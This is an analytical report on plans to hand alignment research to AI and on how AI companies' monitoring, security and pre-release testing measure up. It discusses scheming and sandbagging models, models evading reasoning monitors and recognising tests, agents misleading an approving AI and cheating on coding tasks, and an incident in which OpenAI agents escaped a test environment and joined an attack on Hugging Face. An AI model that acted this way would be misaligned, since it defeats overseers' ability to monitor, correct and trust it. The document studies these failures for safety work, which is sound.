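Carlsmith aims for a stage where AI does the research itself and people review it. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People wouldn't have to approve each step, but could read the work as it appears and intervene only if they found a problem. Carlsmith thinks this AI would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could then help build one.

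In a full handoff, which Greenblatt calls deference, AI does nearly all the work of building and aligning its successors, deals with outside dangers, and makes the strategic decisions. By then people could not stop the AI if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. A company can reach a full handoff gradually by handing over some tasks before others.

A company that still reviews its AI systems' work can also hand over research without deciding to. Clymer imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, which would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. Even at ten minutes per task, the company would need about 200 full-time reviewers. Clymer thinks that people who still approve the work are then a rubber stamp, and that the company has already handed it over to the agents.

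The conditions become stricter as people do less:

| Condition | AI assists | AI does the research and people review it | Full handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI isn't scheming | Desirable, but control can limit the harm if it is | Necessary unless reviewers can catch sabotage and get the AI's best work anyway | Necessary |
| It does good work that is hard to check | People do this work | Necessary for a growing share of the work | Necessary |
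| It has good judgement | People set the strategy | People still set the strategy | Necessary, at about the level of top human experts |
| It stays aligned as it builds successors | People train and test each new model | People decide whether to trust each new model | Necessary, with little human help |

### Safer than the alternative

Clymer asks only whether handing a task to AI is safer than keeping people in charge of it. As in his plan for Magma, the AI must be more capable and more trustworthy than the people it replaces. By trustworthy he means that it will stay as safe as it looked in tests until the task is finished. He points out that human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and may tamper with training data, so removing them can reduce the risk.

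He expects it to be fairly easy to tell how capable the AI is, because staff will work with it every day and see whether it outperforms them. It is harder to show that the AI can be trusted, since an AI can behave well in a test for the wrong reasons.

Greenblatt compares handoff with everything else a company could do in the time it has. A company with a reckless rival close behind might hand over to AI it considers risky, because it expects the rival to do worse. He thinks it could make sense to hand over even to AI that is probably scheming if there were almost no time left.

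Neither comparison shows that the risk is acceptable. Clymer says he isn't trying to assess the absolute level of risk, and Greenblatt says that deferring to AI systems in a rush poses huge risks. A company could satisfy both of them and still be risking everyone's future, as it could if it followed a minimal plan.

### Ruling out scheming

Clymer's main argument for trusting an AI requires the company to test it on work similar to the work it will take over and, because a scheming AI would behave well in tests, to rule out that it is faking. A sharp change in the AI's behaviour when the real work began would then be surprising, unless an outsider had tampered with it.

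If a company can't be sure of this, Clymer suggests extra layers of protection. AI systems could watch one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to cause harm. He compares this to a hated dictator who stays in power because his opponents can't coordinate. The company could also promise AI systems a share of the benefits if they behave well. Or it could have closely supervised AI study whether to hand over, until further human research seemed unlikely to change the answer.

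Clymer expects that more capable AI will eventually escape the mutual surveillance. Greenblatt doubts that an approach based mostly on control could work for a full handoff, because the AI would decide the overall strategy and nobody could check whether that strategy was good.

At the stage where people still review the research, Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with scheming. It may not arise in the models a company wants to use. The company may detect and prevent it. Or the company may get good research out of AI that is scheming, an approach he finds quite scary. A scheming AI could hold back its best ideas as well as sabotage its work, and reviewers who are good at spotting bad research may not notice that good research is missing.

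A commenter on Clymer's essay asked what a company should do once it detects an AI reasoning about betraying it, since training might only teach the AI to hide such thoughts. Clymer replied that the company could train against one detection tool and use a different one to check whether the behaviour was really gone. The commenter thought this missed the central difficulty, which is that the company mostly won't know whether it has made progress or destroyed its own evidence. Clymer agreed that this trial and error is tricky and requires some paranoia.

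The share of the risk that comes from scheming depends on the company. Greenblatt thinks that by default, somewhat more of the risk comes from AI that isn't scheming but isn't wise, capable or aligned enough for the job than from scheming. For a careful company that is months ahead of its competitors, he thinks most of the remaining risk is scheming. This makes sense if a few months of honest testing can greatly improve an AI's judgement but do much less to expose an AI that is good at passing tests.

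### Work that is hard to check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Ordinary science is less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics settle many of its disagreements. Conceptual research can't be settled by either, so people can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy and predicting the distant future. He also includes some alignment work, such as overall strategies and the part of a safety case that fits all the evidence together.

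People have a good record of judging experiments but a much weaker one of judging philosophy, so Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be easier to automate safely. He would use it to work out how far to trust AI with other alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps readers find them.

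A company can also judge the AI instead of its work, as a reader may trust a physics textbook because of who wrote it. If people can check easy and medium problems but not hard ones, they can train the AI on the easy ones and test whether it stays reliable on the medium ones. That gives them some evidence about how reliable it will be on the hard ones, provided the AI isn't deliberately misleading them.

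Greenblatt thinks such tests will give useful evidence but not high confidence. Suppose an AI will have six months after handoff and works 50 times as fast as a person. A trial lasting a fifth of that time, about five weeks, would cover roughly five years of human work. The company could spare the time for the trial, but people might need many months or even years to judge the result if the project were mostly conceptual. He thinks the testing will probably be a huge mess if a company has to do it all in a few months.

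Handoff also requires good judgement, which to Greenblatt means forming accurate beliefs where there is little feedback and choosing well between risky options. For instance, the AI would have to decide when to make its successors more capable and when to work on safety instead. He would be content with AI that behaved about as well as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. But thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies would have to keep behaving that way for months while working at high speed, without persuading one another of strange beliefs.

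Greenblatt doesn't think handoff is ruled out by safety researchers' strong disagreement about what to do, though that disagreement seems to show that good judgement in this field is very hard to achieve. He names four people who disagree a great deal, among them Kokotajlo and Soares, and thinks AI with judgement as good as any of theirs would probably be good enough. In his view, poor judgement within that range might make the work five times slower without ruining it. But Kokotajlo supports Plan A and Soares's institute favours a shutdown, so whose judgement the AI copies could decide whether development continues.

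### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt doesn't expect the first AI that takes over safety research to be perfect, but he hopes it will be good enough to make the next one better, and that each later system will do the same. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "basin of good deference". The name comes from picturing a ball in a bowl that rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a large one.

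The argument needs all of these premises:

- A sound start. The first AI isn't scheming and really tries to do what its developers want, even in work they can't check.
- Improvement. It is wise and competent enough to make a successor that is more aligned and wiser than itself, and better at managing the situation.
- Repetition. Each successor can do the same for the one after it, although the systems become more capable and the problems change.
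- Speed. The AI systems can do all this quickly enough to deal with rivals and other outside dangers.
- Continued correction. Each system lets the people in charge correct it and shut it down, and builds successors that do too.

If all these conditions hold, the company only has to get the first system into the basin, not solve alignment for superintelligence.

The premise of repetition matters most over many generations. If each generation removes a fifth of the flaws it inherits, about 11% of the original flaws remain after ten generations. If each generation adds a fifth instead, the flaws grow to about six times their original number. Two companies could start with equally good AI, yet one could end up with far fewer flaws and the other with far more, because of a small difference in how well the AI corrects its successors. The companies might not be able to measure that difference beforehand.

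Clymer uses the same picture of a ball in a bowl, but says he doesn't know whether it applies in practice. He thinks AI could correct gradual changes as well as people could, but only if its copies don't all fail together. A persuasive but mistaken argument might spread through identical AI systems when a person might have seen the mistake. He therefore wants AI systems to be as unlikely to share a failure with each other as a person and an AI are.

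The premise about speed depends on what Greenblatt calls a tax, which is the extra research needed to keep the AI in the basin, as a percentage of the research needed to make it more capable. A tax of 100% means equal effort on each, so a rival that had the same resources but ignored safety could advance about twice as fast. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be close to zero or as high as 1,000%, and he expects it to fall as AI labour becomes plentiful.

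People can make up for some of an AI system's weaknesses at the start. If the AI were ready for everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later system was ready. But this gets harder as the AI gets faster, because every strategic decision has to wait for a person.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know how it works or how hard it is to get into. His estimate of a better than 90% chance of success assumes a good start, so it applies only once the hardest condition has been met.

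### What AI could do by late 2026

The best results so far concern problems that researchers can measure, such as the ten alignment failures in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method could use one chip for about 30 minutes.

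The agents' score was the product of the improvements on three to five tests, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. The researchers also kept one test hidden. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untreated model on the hidden test. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every test without damaging the model's general abilities, though the researchers would probably have fixed some of these problems if they could have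 tested and revised their ideas.

The price difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. However, people still chose the failures and the tests, which required most of the judgement.

In an earlier experiment, AI agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles people trying to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

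One part of the August experiment bears directly on the basin argument. With only about 2,400 training examples, Claude Sonnet 5 made the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 better aligned, at least on ten failures that people had defined. The experiment doesn't show whether the improved model would do the same for its own successor. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

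AI systems do much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test includes only the 92 pairs they felt strongly about. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

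Fable 5 got about 55 pairs right and the expert about 71, while guessing would get 46. With so few pairs, chance could move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than guessing.

A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The score measures agreement with experts, so if the experts share a mistake, a model that avoids it will lose points.

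A larger test of AI research in general supports the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on chance of success and closest on presentation. Polished proposals may therefore look better to reviewers than they are. The proposals least like any human paper did worst, so they were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked.

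Reviewing the research is difficult too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often came away with wrong impressions. In the August experiment, eight of the 1,601 methods involved an attempt to mislead the AI that approved proposals, for example by disguising a forbidden plan. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the count might have missed better-hidden attempts.

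### What the gap means for the plans

By late 2026, AI could do safety research under human review on problems for which people had already built good tests, but it had not shown the judgement that full handoff requires. A company that hands safety research to its AI because the AI excels at measurable work would be assuming that this ability extends to work that is harder to measure.

The gap also limits how much time AI can save. If half of safety research is measurable and AI does that half 20 times as fast, while the other half continues at its old speed, the research as a whole goes only 1.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed. The Plan C roadmap estimates that safety research will go about five times as fast once AI makes research labour 15 times as productive. If AI gave no help with hard-to-judge work, that estimate could hold only if such work made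 up no more than about 14% of the total.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI searches for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. A company following this advice would move its best researchers away from measurable problems well before handoff. They would look for failures that nobody has a test for yet, since the agents need a test score to work toward.

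Carlsmith's order of work still seems reasonable, because AI can already help with experiments on review methods. But these experiments take time to produce a reliable way of judging conceptual work, and a company only a few months ahead may reach handoff before it has one.

### Wrong answers that look right

Soares worries that people working with AI will settle on wrong answers. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a similar problem with Clymer in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. He asked how people can train AI to give them good arguments about alignment if they can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

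Yudkowsky's example is Open Philanthropy in 2020, which he says expected human-level AI around 2050. Suppose Open Philanthropy had trained an AI on the organization's writing to say whether that date rested on groundless thinking, and its judges always gave the prize to whoever reassured them. Yudkowsky saw no way for the AI to learn to tell the judges they were wrong. Training would reward it for finding and exploiting flaws in their judgement.

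Clymer answered that the company should train the AI to copy how people improve their views, not the views they hold now. If the AI responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and isn't faking, it should reach conclusions about as good as those people would reach after years of work. As an illustration, he suggested an AI that imitates a researcher for three months, then builds an imitation that can work for six months, and so on.

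A commenter objected that many short-lived copies can't replace one researcher who thinks for a long time, and that the organisation Ought had tried roughly this without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best. He expected AI instead to gain most of its ability from tasks with checkable answers, followed by some training on harder ones. The commenter asked why good performance on the checkable tasks should carry over to the harder ones. The 2026 results make that a fair question, although the models in *TASTE* may have had little training in judging proposals.

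Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could persuade a company that a badly misaligned AI is safe even if no AI is sabotaging the work. The AIs doing the research share training data and are often the same model, and their human colleagues have blind spots in common too. Bowkis and colleagues explain that people treat results that depend on the same assumption as independent support, so the overall conclusion can be wrong even if each piece of evidence is right.

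AI agents can approach research in very similar ways. When the agents in the August experiment worked on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. It worked well on the tests, so using it wasn't a mistake, but if it had a hidden flaw, nearly all the methods would have shared it.

Greenblatt replies that human researchers working alone would have the same problem with hard questions, so the problem is no reason to prefer them. AI systems would also provide enough labour to pursue several strategies at once, and a company could combine systems that reason in different ways. This is a good answer to someone who wants people to do the same research in the same few months, but not to Soares, who would rather nobody went ahead. Greenblatt accepts that the absolute risk might still be high.

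### Companies that don't use AI for safety

As Dickens warned, a company could have AI that meets every condition and still not use it for safety. Carlsmith agrees that a company might invest too little computing power, money, staff or time. His answer is simply that the company has to do the work and make time for it.

Companies need many of the same abilities for commercial reasons, which partly answers this concern. Customers want AI that follows instructions and does good work on business strategy or drug research, where results can take years to judge. Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into this, and some of their methods should also work for alignment research. But the methods may arrive too late if companies automate capabilities research first and leave other sciences until their AI is much more powerful.

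Greenblatt also expects commercial pressure to lead companies to do a reasonable share of the work needed before the handover, but not to eliminate scheming. A scheming AI looks as good to customers as an honest one, or better, because it is trying to impress them. Competition also gives companies little reason to improve an AI's judgement on questions that take years to settle.

Companies may even prefer AI without good judgement. An honest and perceptive AI might tell staff that their company is being reckless, and Greenblatt thinks the company could respond by training it not to. Handoff sounds frightening, so a company might also deny that it was handing over safety research and never do the work that would make the handoff safer.

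Even a successful handoff doesn't help much if the company ignores the AI's advice to slow down. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance with no takeover risk. An AI that accepts correction, as his plan requires, would have to let those leaders proceed.

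## Company safeguards measured against the plans: readable reasoning, monitoring and security

Under the plans, a company should keep its models' reasoning readable, monitor the agents its own staff use, protect its models from theft, and test them for misalignment before release, all long before it hands research to AI. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differed widely in how much of this they did and how much they disclosed.

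### Readable reasoning

Hobbhahn would let a company's running costs double to keep its models' reasoning readable. One very inexpensive way to help keep it readable is to avoid rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes while reasoning. A model trained with such rewards or penalties may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still act on them.

OpenAI endorses this rule in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The company also disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of the reasoning of models it had already released. It fixed the faulty reward systems and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less informative.

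Anthropic has repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to the reward system by accident during training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). This happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because staff were unsure whether they were supposed to avoid doing so.

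Redwood Research thinks someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by checking 100 random examples of what the reward system received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a sample of that size will contain about eight of them, with roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing none. The smaller error would have been much harder to find, since 100 examples would have had less than a 1% chance of including a faulty episode. Redwood Research guesses that a process good enough to protect Mythos would have taken one person a couple of weeks to build.

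It isn't clear how much harm the errors did. Greenblatt thinks Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think the errors are the main cause. Claude sometimes does its thinking in its answers, so training on the answers probably shapes the reasoning too. Anthropic also relies little on readable reasoning in its risk reports, and Redwood Research expects the company to take more care over the safeguards it does rely on. Anthropic had some grounds for relying little on readable reasoning, since it had found in its own experiments that models' written reasoning was on average a less faithful account of how they reached an answer when the question was harder. Hobbhahn, by contrast, made readable reasoning his first measure.

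Redwood Research credited OpenAI with protecting its models' reasoning better. But when OpenAI began releasing its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it warned of a "substantial decrease" in how much the model's reasoning reveals about misbehaviour (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra could also evade the monitors when testers told it to, though OpenAI thinks this may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and says that keeping reasoning monitorable is still a core goal of its research.

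The trend continued in November. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A company can therefore follow the rule about training and still end up with a model whose written reasoning is less informative. More capable models can do more without writing anything down, and a model's design also matters. According to Forkast, Shlegeris has warned that scaling up "opaque recurrence", in which a model passes unreadable internal states from one step of its reasoning to the next, could destroy this kind of monitoring. Hobbhahn had wanted companies to give such designs low priority.

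### Monitoring agents inside the company

Stein-Perlman suggests in *What AI companies should do* that a large fraction of AI risk may come from companies using AI to develop AI. Agents doing that work need access to computing power and to the models, and a misaligned agent could use this access to run unmonitored copies of itself.

OpenAI has disclosed the most about how it monitors coding agents used inside the company. By June 2026 it monitored all standard uses of them. One of its most capable reasoning models reads each agent's full history, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that seem to go against the user's intentions or break security rules.

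This was not enough for agents that work for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in July, staff using a new model saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company suspended access. Before restoring it to a limited group, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor. But the company had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the test gives little evidence of how they would handle a new kind. The user also decides whether a paused session continues, and may get used to dismissing warnings.

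In August, OpenAI announced an expansion of its monitoring, which had concentrated on the uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. The monitoring now covers everything Astra does, along with all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. An automated investigator reviews suspicious activity and can alert staff. The monitoring requires about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

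If a company's agents use half its computing power, monitoring all of them at OpenAI's rate takes 10% of the total, far more than the 3% or less that Shlegeris's ten employees would have. A company can only monitor this much if its leaders agree to provide the computing power. The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing power it now monitors.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI trains models without internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI published this response time in November.

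The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. The full response time also includes noticing the problem and deciding to stop, which could take much longer. Even in 35 seconds, an AI working 50 times as fast as a person would do about half an hour of a person's work.

The other four companies had disclosed less by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. None of the descriptions it gathered from them includes a response time.

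- Anthropic promises to reach an "eyes on everything" state once its models can automate research in key fields. It would keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for bad behaviour by staff or models. It lists stricter measures, such as preventing unauthorised changes to models, only as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also acknowledges that AI will do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and could use that position to hide evidence.
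- Google DeepMind says it will add safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning in high-risk internal uses, if it considers the risk unacceptable without them.
- Meta promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI, with summaries for the authorities where appropriate. It doesn't link them directly to misalignment.
- xAI had no public plan that the institute could find.

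### Security against theft

Hobbhahn wants SL4, which should stop routine state attacks, by the time AI can replace a top researcher. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI has doubled the pace of progress, and METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic has reached or nearly reached that threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's security meets the level it recommends. The Future of Life Institute doesn't assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

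The companies' public statements are hard to compare with RAND's scale. The ASL-3 security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 covers attacks by most criminal groups but not by state programmes that specifically target the company, so it falls short of SL4. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring its strictest safeguards for all work involving Astra, which it thinks may have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. It kept much of that work on hold until it could move the work to more secure systems. Even OpenAI's strictest safeguards could be weaker than SL4.

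Training a model without internet access addresses one of the threats Hobbhahn names, that the model could copy itself out of the company. It does much less against a dishonest employee, and a model that serves customers needs some outside connection.

In 2025 Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scored companies on whether they were preparing to protect their models against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Google DeepMind got 5%, Anthropic 3%, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0%. This standard is higher than SL4, so the scores may understate how close a company is to Hobbhahn's target. They also rely on public information. Stein-Perlman suggested that companies could support their security claims without helping attackers by hiring specialists to try to break in and publishing a summary with the sensitive details removed.

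### Testing for misalignment before release

*Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman's strategy for catching and correcting misalignment at Anthropic, is the closest thing to a minimal plan from inside a company. Like Hobbhahn, Bowman assumes that timelines are short and that no theoretical breakthrough will arrive in time. He bets that after a fairly small number of attempts, a company will have a model that sets off no alarms for misalignment, and that this model is very likely to be aligned.

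His case for giving this strategy priority has four premises:

- Some known technique would probably reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it could do irreversible harm.
- Ordinary training could plausibly produce such a model, so the checks are necessary.
- Existing training methods can produce an adequately aligned model, at least under ideal conditions.
- Researchers won't soon understand misalignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will work.

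Bowman thinks half a dozen well-made checks would be enough for roughly human-level AI, because no such model could get past all of them at once. To test this, researchers who know every check would build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it through. If they succeed, the checks need work, but the company learns much less if they fail, since a model could be misaligned in ways they didn't try.

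Anthropic used an early version of this approach on Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed the model cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed the problem by changing the training. Bowman wrote in 2025 that, of the cases of misalignment that had arisen by themselves, essentially none were clearly impossible to catch with thorough testing before release.

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 makes that less reassuring, because its tests missed failures that appeared once staff used the model for long tasks. Better tests might have caught them. Bowman's strategy allows for missed failures by treating monitoring after release as a second set of bumpers. But monitoring can make up for a test that missed a problem only if the harm is still small or reversible when someone notices it.

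A more basic problem is that models can recognise tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while Astra never did. But Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs that Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it was reasoning at length. These figures come from different tests, so one can't be used to correct the other. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised more of the tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

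Several of Bowman's checks work better when a model's reasoning is readable, so anything that makes it less readable weakens all of them. Redwood Research argues that a company relying on bumpers depends completely on accurate measurements, and that Anthropic's accidental training on reasoning shows its processes aren't yet reliable enough.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have a different objection, that "detection is not prevention". Bowman's strategy partly answers this objection, since the company retrains any model that fails. But retraining takes time, and Bowman says the plan works only if competition and regulation let developers take as long as they need. A company that will delay for at most three months can't promise to take that long.

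The other companies' approaches are less developed or less public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company describes full safety cases, which Bowman wanted for more capable models, as an aspiration. In April 2025, Google DeepMind proposed making safety cases by arguing either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards would catch it. Meta has added loss of control to the risks in its safety framework.

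xAI has the weakest record of the five. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card even though it had committed to sharing its test results. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month after the model came out, no longer contained those thresholds.

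### The scorecards

Three organisations have scored the companies, each measuring something different. AI Lab Watch used public evidence to score companies on actions that Stein-Perlman thought they should take. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Anthropic 14% for planning for dangerous AI, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0%. He stopped maintaining the site that September, so the scores don't reflect any changes made in 2026.

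SaferAI rates only what companies write in their safety frameworks. Segerie cites its 2025 ratings, which gave Anthropic 35% and all the best practices combined 59%. In a December 2025 paper, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, the median was 18%, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have got 51%. SaferAI's website has also given the 51% figure as 53%, according to beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. The December paper covers Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which was replaced in February 2026.

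The Future of Life Institute's index covers company practice more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the results with those of the two previous editions and SaferAI's paper.

| Company | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
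|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | F | 21% |
| xAI | D | D | F | F | 16% |

The existential safety grades are the most relevant to the plans, because they cover companies' strategies for keeping advanced AI under control, their monitoring of internal AI and their safety research. The institute found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring that AI at or above human level is controlled or aligned. None of the nine companies it assessed had published a plan with numerical limits on the risk of failure.

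The overall grades cover much that the plans barely mention, such as watermarks and military contracts. They don't certify that a company's models are safe, as eWEEK points out in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The index also counts whether a company answers the institute's survey and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company with careful safeguards would therefore lose some credit if it opposed such a ban.

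SaferAI's method has a different bias, because it rewards firm wording. Its paper places Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Meta's framework describes risks and monitoring in more detail than Google DeepMind's and leaves less to the company's discretion. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third.

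### Neglect or non-disclosure

Some of the low scores probably reflect secrecy. The Chinese company Z.ai has no public plan for monitoring the AI it uses internally, but it told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it records all its models' inputs and outputs, keeps the records for at least 30 days, and checks all of them for abnormal activity. xAI answered earlier surveys but not the 2026 one, and its grade fell from D to F. The institute says it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and can't verify what companies report.

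Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be too low for companies that have good practices but document little, and too high for companies that promise a lot and don't follow through. They argue that a low score still matters because companies ought to publish the commitments being scored.

Their figures help show where secrecy is a plausible excuse. The gap between the median company and the best practices combined is largest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there is 20%, against 75% for the best practices. Other companies have already published these commitments, so the rest could too without revealing much. The gap is smallest in setting and measuring acceptable risk, where the median is 17% and the best practices reach only 28%. No company does this well, perhaps because the methods are still immature. Companies have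 the strongest reason for secrecy about their security, which is also the area outsiders know least about.

Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that there are about 40 fairly easy safety measures, and that he doubts companies will adopt them. This suggests that the problem is neglect, whereas five years earlier he had expected that addressing misalignment would require deep new insights. One reader recalled that he meant the measures for AI of roughly human level, not superintelligence. The number is a rough estimate, and none of the scorecards measures companies against these 40 items, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of them.

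The record on readable reasoning supports him. Checking 100 examples is among the easiest safety measures, yet Anthropic, the company with the highest scores, trained several models before it caught the error. Secrecy can't explain this, because Anthropic disclosed the mistake itself. OpenAI's monitoring counts against the most pessimistic version of his view, since the company is putting substantial resources into it. But OpenAI expanded it only after its own models had misbehaved, a year and a half after Hobbhahn asked companies to build such monitoring.

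Future scores may be harder to interpret because a California law, SB 53, gives companies a reason both to keep their safety promises and to promise less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate them.

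## Company decisions measured against the plans: pausing, publishing plans and outside checks

The plans call for companies to stop training, publish their own plans and let outsiders see internal data. A safety team can build a monitor, but only a company's leaders can make these decisions. In 2026, OpenAI stopped training twice after its agents escaped, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and outside evaluators saw far more than before.

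### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents got out of the test environment and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been treating the trouble as a security incident since 5 July, according to 日本時事新聞, but it did not discover the attack until 20 July.

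Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, thought the agents were trying to get a high score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Most of the plans focus mainly on scheming, but these agents seriously damaged the company's containment without it.

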